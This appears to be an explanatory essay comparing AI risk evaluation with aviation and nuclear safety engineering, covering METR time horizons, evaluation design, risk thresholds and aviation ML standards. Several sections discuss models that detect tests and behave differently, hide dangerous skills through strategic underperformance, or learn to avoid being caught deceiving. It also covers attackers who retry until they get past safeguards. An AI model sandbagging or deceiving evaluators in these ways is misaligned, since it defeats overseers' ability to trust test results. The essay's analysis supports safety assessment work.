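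Using different kinds of safeguards helps. A model can persuade a monitor, and perhaps a human reviewer, but persuasion doesn't work on a physical barrier such as a disconnected cable. Such barriers fail for other reasons, including the misconfiguration that let Anthropic's models reach the internet during tests. Still, a developer that combines a physical barrier with a monitor has a better argument that its safeguards are independent than one that uses two monitors based on the same model.

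### A design that changes every few months

Regulators approve a particular aeroplane or reactor design, and the manufacturer or owner must justify later changes. Many small changes can add up to a large one, as they did with the 737 MAX, but Boeing made those changes over half a century.

AI evaluators have much less time. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. METR's original chart showed this length doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate it grows eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks in November and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

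ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But if the horizon doubles every four months, an error of that size equals only about five months of progress.

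Growth may also be speeding up. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

AI tests become outdated as models improve, whereas engineers who test pumps don't need a harder test every year. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report*, the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Longer tasks are expensive to create because people have to complete them first for comparison. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

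Progress is also uneven across tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An evaluator therefore can't safely use progress in coding to predict progress in tasks that require judgement.

Developers usually give a model a new version name when they change its weights after release, so evaluators can at least test a fixed version. They may also be able to reuse much of their work on the company's monitoring and access controls when a new version comes out. But regulation changes much more slowly than the models do, and the FAA took 18 years to produce its common safety criteria for whole aeroplanes.

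### Where will people use it?

An aeroplane has limits on its speed, altitude and temperature, and a reactor stays in one place. These boundaries let engineers decide which conditions to test. Engineers can still misjudge those conditions, as the owner of Fukushima Daiichi did when it underestimated how high a tsunami could be.

People use a general-purpose model in conversations, in software and through agents that control other tools. The same model may advise a child and operate a company's database. A developer can restrict which tools the model can use or who has access to it, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. A developer that publishes the model for anyone to download loses most of this control.

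Results from test tasks may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

This is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizon as a forecast of what a model will do in an office. It is weaker evidence that the models are harmless, because a criminal may be able to choose a task that is more like a benchmark than like messy office work.

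### Does a test change the behaviour?

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. Engineers testing a valve don't have this problem, although they do worry that test conditions may differ from those in service.

Several models in 2026, including Astra and Mythos 5, recognised or suspected that they were being tested. This could make them behave better than in ordinary use, or worse if they take risks because they think the consequences are imaginary. A tester who sees good behaviour therefore has to ask whether the model would behave the same way if it thought the situation was real.

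Training can make the problem worse by turning a visible failure into a latent one. MIRI's engineer compares the two kinds of failure to a flat tyre on a moving car, which the driver soon notices, and a flat spare in the boot. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it deceiving someone in a test, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid getting caught. In the second case, training has made the deception harder to detect, whereas inspecting a spare tyre doesn't make a puncture harder to find.

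This affects evidence about every other risk. Take an evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous biological skill. If it does, and it tries its best, a test will reveal the skill 95% of the time. Assume there are no false alarms. If the test finds nothing, the probability that the model has the skill falls to about 0.6%:

0.1 × 0.05 ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.0055

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that a model with the skill would hide it. The test would then miss the skill 24% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05), and the same clean result would leave a probability of about 2.6% that the model has the skill. This is nearly five times the earlier figure, even though the biology test is unchanged. Only specialists in deception can estimate the 20%, so they and the biology evaluators need to share their results.

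Evaluators can look for hidden skills. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about things that might make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that the review helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, and that OpenAI's answers increased its confidence in the results. These checks are useful as long as the model's reasoning is readable and honest and the developer answers accurately. Evaluators can also compare test results with behaviour in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

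### Harm that somebody intends

Most of the engineering methods described so far deal with accidents. Airlines and nuclear plants also face hijackers and saboteurs, but they protect against them mainly with separate security measures, such as locked cockpit doors and armed guards. A nuclear PRA typically leaves out sabotage.

Many of the worst harms that AI evaluators worry about require someone to intend them, and someone who fails can try another way. Suppose a safeguard blocks 99% of the ways of asking for something dangerous. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 different ways has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, and someone who tries 500 has a more than 99% chance. Anyone who succeeds can also publish the method, which would let others succeed on their first attempt.

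A failure rate from ordinary use can't show how a safeguard would perform against an attacker. Threat modelling, red teams and SaferAI's cyber models take attackers into account, but their results would become outdated if attackers changed their methods. Corrosion, by contrast, doesn't change in response to a new inspection schedule.

### How much risk is acceptable?

A brake engineer knows an analysis has passed when it meets the limit of one in a billion. Reactor owners also have numerical limits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the American limit for core damage as 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the French limit as ten times stricter. British regulators rely less on fixed numbers and ask operators to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. In each country, though, a public authority decides what risk is acceptable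 and can refuse a licence.

AI companies set most of their own thresholds. MIRI's engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards. The engineer says the largest single risk American oil companies routinely accept is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death.

The EU's Code of Practice calls on companies that sign it to decide who is responsible for managing risk. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the European Commission's digital policy department, lists four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It also explains how they reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. A company that follows this part of the Code will know who has to judge a risk, but not how large a risk society would accept.

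Outside evaluators also lack a regulator's powers. METR could not publish the evidence that Anthropic redacted from its November assessment, or require Anthropic to act on its conclusions.

Other industries also took time to develop limits. The NRC adopted its safety goals in 1986, eleven years after the *Reactor Safety Study*. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams only after several had failed in the 1970s. These examples show that engineers can start estimating risk before society has decided how much to accept, but they don't justify waiting for an accident before deciding.

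### What aviation does with machine learning

Aviation engineers have begun to use machine learning, which directly tests how well their methods fit it. They still assess the whole aeroplane but have changed how they check the machine-learning component.

Aviation needed a new standard for AI because the existing ones assume that engineers can trace each piece of software to a requirement. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* reviews why those standards can't be used reliably for AI. SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, then began writing the new standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe.

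SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, describes a draft standard for learned models. The draft treats one or more models, together with the data processing they need, as a single unit. Engineers use existing standards for the rest of the system. They must still do a functional hazard assessment, and they can't use the new standard if that assessment shows that a failure would be too serious.

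The limit is level C on the five-level scale of development assurance, which corresponds to a "major" failure condition. The draft would therefore not cover a model whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. The other restrictions would also exclude most general-purpose models:

| What the first issue of the draft requires | How a typical general-purpose model compares |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning, from examples with known answers | Developers also train it by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards |
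| No learning after deployment | Its internal numbers usually stay fixed, but its memory and tools can change |
| An FHA of the system's functions | Users can keep finding new functions |
| A failure no worse than "major" | Some of the possible harms would be catastrophic |

The draft also leaves out information security and human factors, although the committee has set up groups to study both. These omissions matter more for a chatbot that criminals can question in private than for a narrow system that a pilot supervises.

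Work on the standard has been slow. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025, SAE and EUROCAE planned to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's project list gives a target of 31 December 2026. A second issue of the standard would cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning.

EASA has taken a broader approach. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that the developer must show that an AI system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain, meaning the conditions in which it is supposed to work. EASA also wants developers to control changes to the system and monitor it in service. It suggests that regulators ask, among other things, what the system should not be used for.

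EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 EASA still had to respond to the public comments, and that a second proposal was due to adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation.

A separate, non-binding concept paper from June 2026 goes further. EASA (2026) announced that the paper adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with people at a distance or absent, and invited comments until August. According to an outside summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the paper also allows large language models, but only with strict limits on how serious a failure could be. It excludes artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost any task, as beyond what regulators can currently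 certify.

EASA accepts that nobody can check every possible behaviour of a learned system. Since engineers can't trace each output to a written rule, they define the conditions the system can handle and collect evidence that it works within them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies this approach to a neural network for avoiding collisions between aircraft, and describes those conditions in more detail than others had for the same use. Such a system needs information such as another aircraft's position and speed, but a chatbot accepts almost any text, so a similar description is much harder to write.

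According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable where people can't understand or track how they reach decisions. This standard would probably rule out many neural networks that EASA might accept after enough testing.

The SAE and EUROCAE draft covers only models that stay fixed after training and have a limited role. EASA is considering a wider range of techniques but still requires a defined function and domain. Neither provides a way to certify a model for whatever users might ask it to do.

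### The argument over transfer

Aviation engineers restrict an AI until it fits their methods, rather than applying those methods to general-purpose models. Sceptics can reasonably say that this is enough to show that the comparison fails. MIRI's engineer thinks traditional risk assessment mostly fails for the long-term effects of smarter-than-human AI, because nobody has relevant failure records and experts disagree widely about the danger.

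The engineer still draws a much stricter conclusion from the comparison. Mature industries don't start an operation unless they can show that it is safe enough, so the engineer argues that companies should not build such AI until people understand how to control it. The engineer accepts the industries' burden of proof but rejects most of their calculations.

Touzet and colleagues argue that mapping the steps from a hazard to a harm helps people find out what they don't know, even if the first estimates are poor. Behrens and Özcan acknowledge that no other sector shares all the main features of advanced AI, but they think several are similar enough to provide useful lessons about oversight.

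The two sides therefore disagree less about how good today's estimates are than about what to do while they are poor. MIRI's engineer would stop the most dangerous work, while Touzet and colleagues would keep improving the estimates and set firm limits for unacceptable events. Developers can't use aviation's draft standard for serious failures, which puts it closer to the engineer's position in those cases. For milder failures, it is closer to Touzet and colleagues' position.

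### Does this weaken the case for combining results?

Some of the differences make a combined assessment less valuable. Without a complete list of uses or good records of rare harms, nobody can calculate a reliable total risk. And without an agreed limit, an integrator could find that a new model has doubled a risk but couldn't determine whether the new level is acceptable. But these problems affect separate evaluations too. For example, a biologist who tests a model separately also doesn't know how everyone will use it.

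Other differences strengthen the case for integrated assessment. Because a model has no separate part for each domain, one change in training can affect its hacking skill, its knowledge of biology and its honesty together. If the model detects that it is being tested, the results in all three areas can be distorted. Safeguards that depend on the same model may fail for the same reason, and an attacker can combine abilities that specialists tested separately. In each case, a specialist who sees only one set of results would probably miss the connection.

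The strongest practical objection is that AI models improve quickly. On METR's trend, by the end of a four-month assessment, the newest model would have about twice the time horizon of the one assessed. An integrator would have to finish most of the assessment before the model arrived, and the developer would have to delay the release if the rest wasn't ready.
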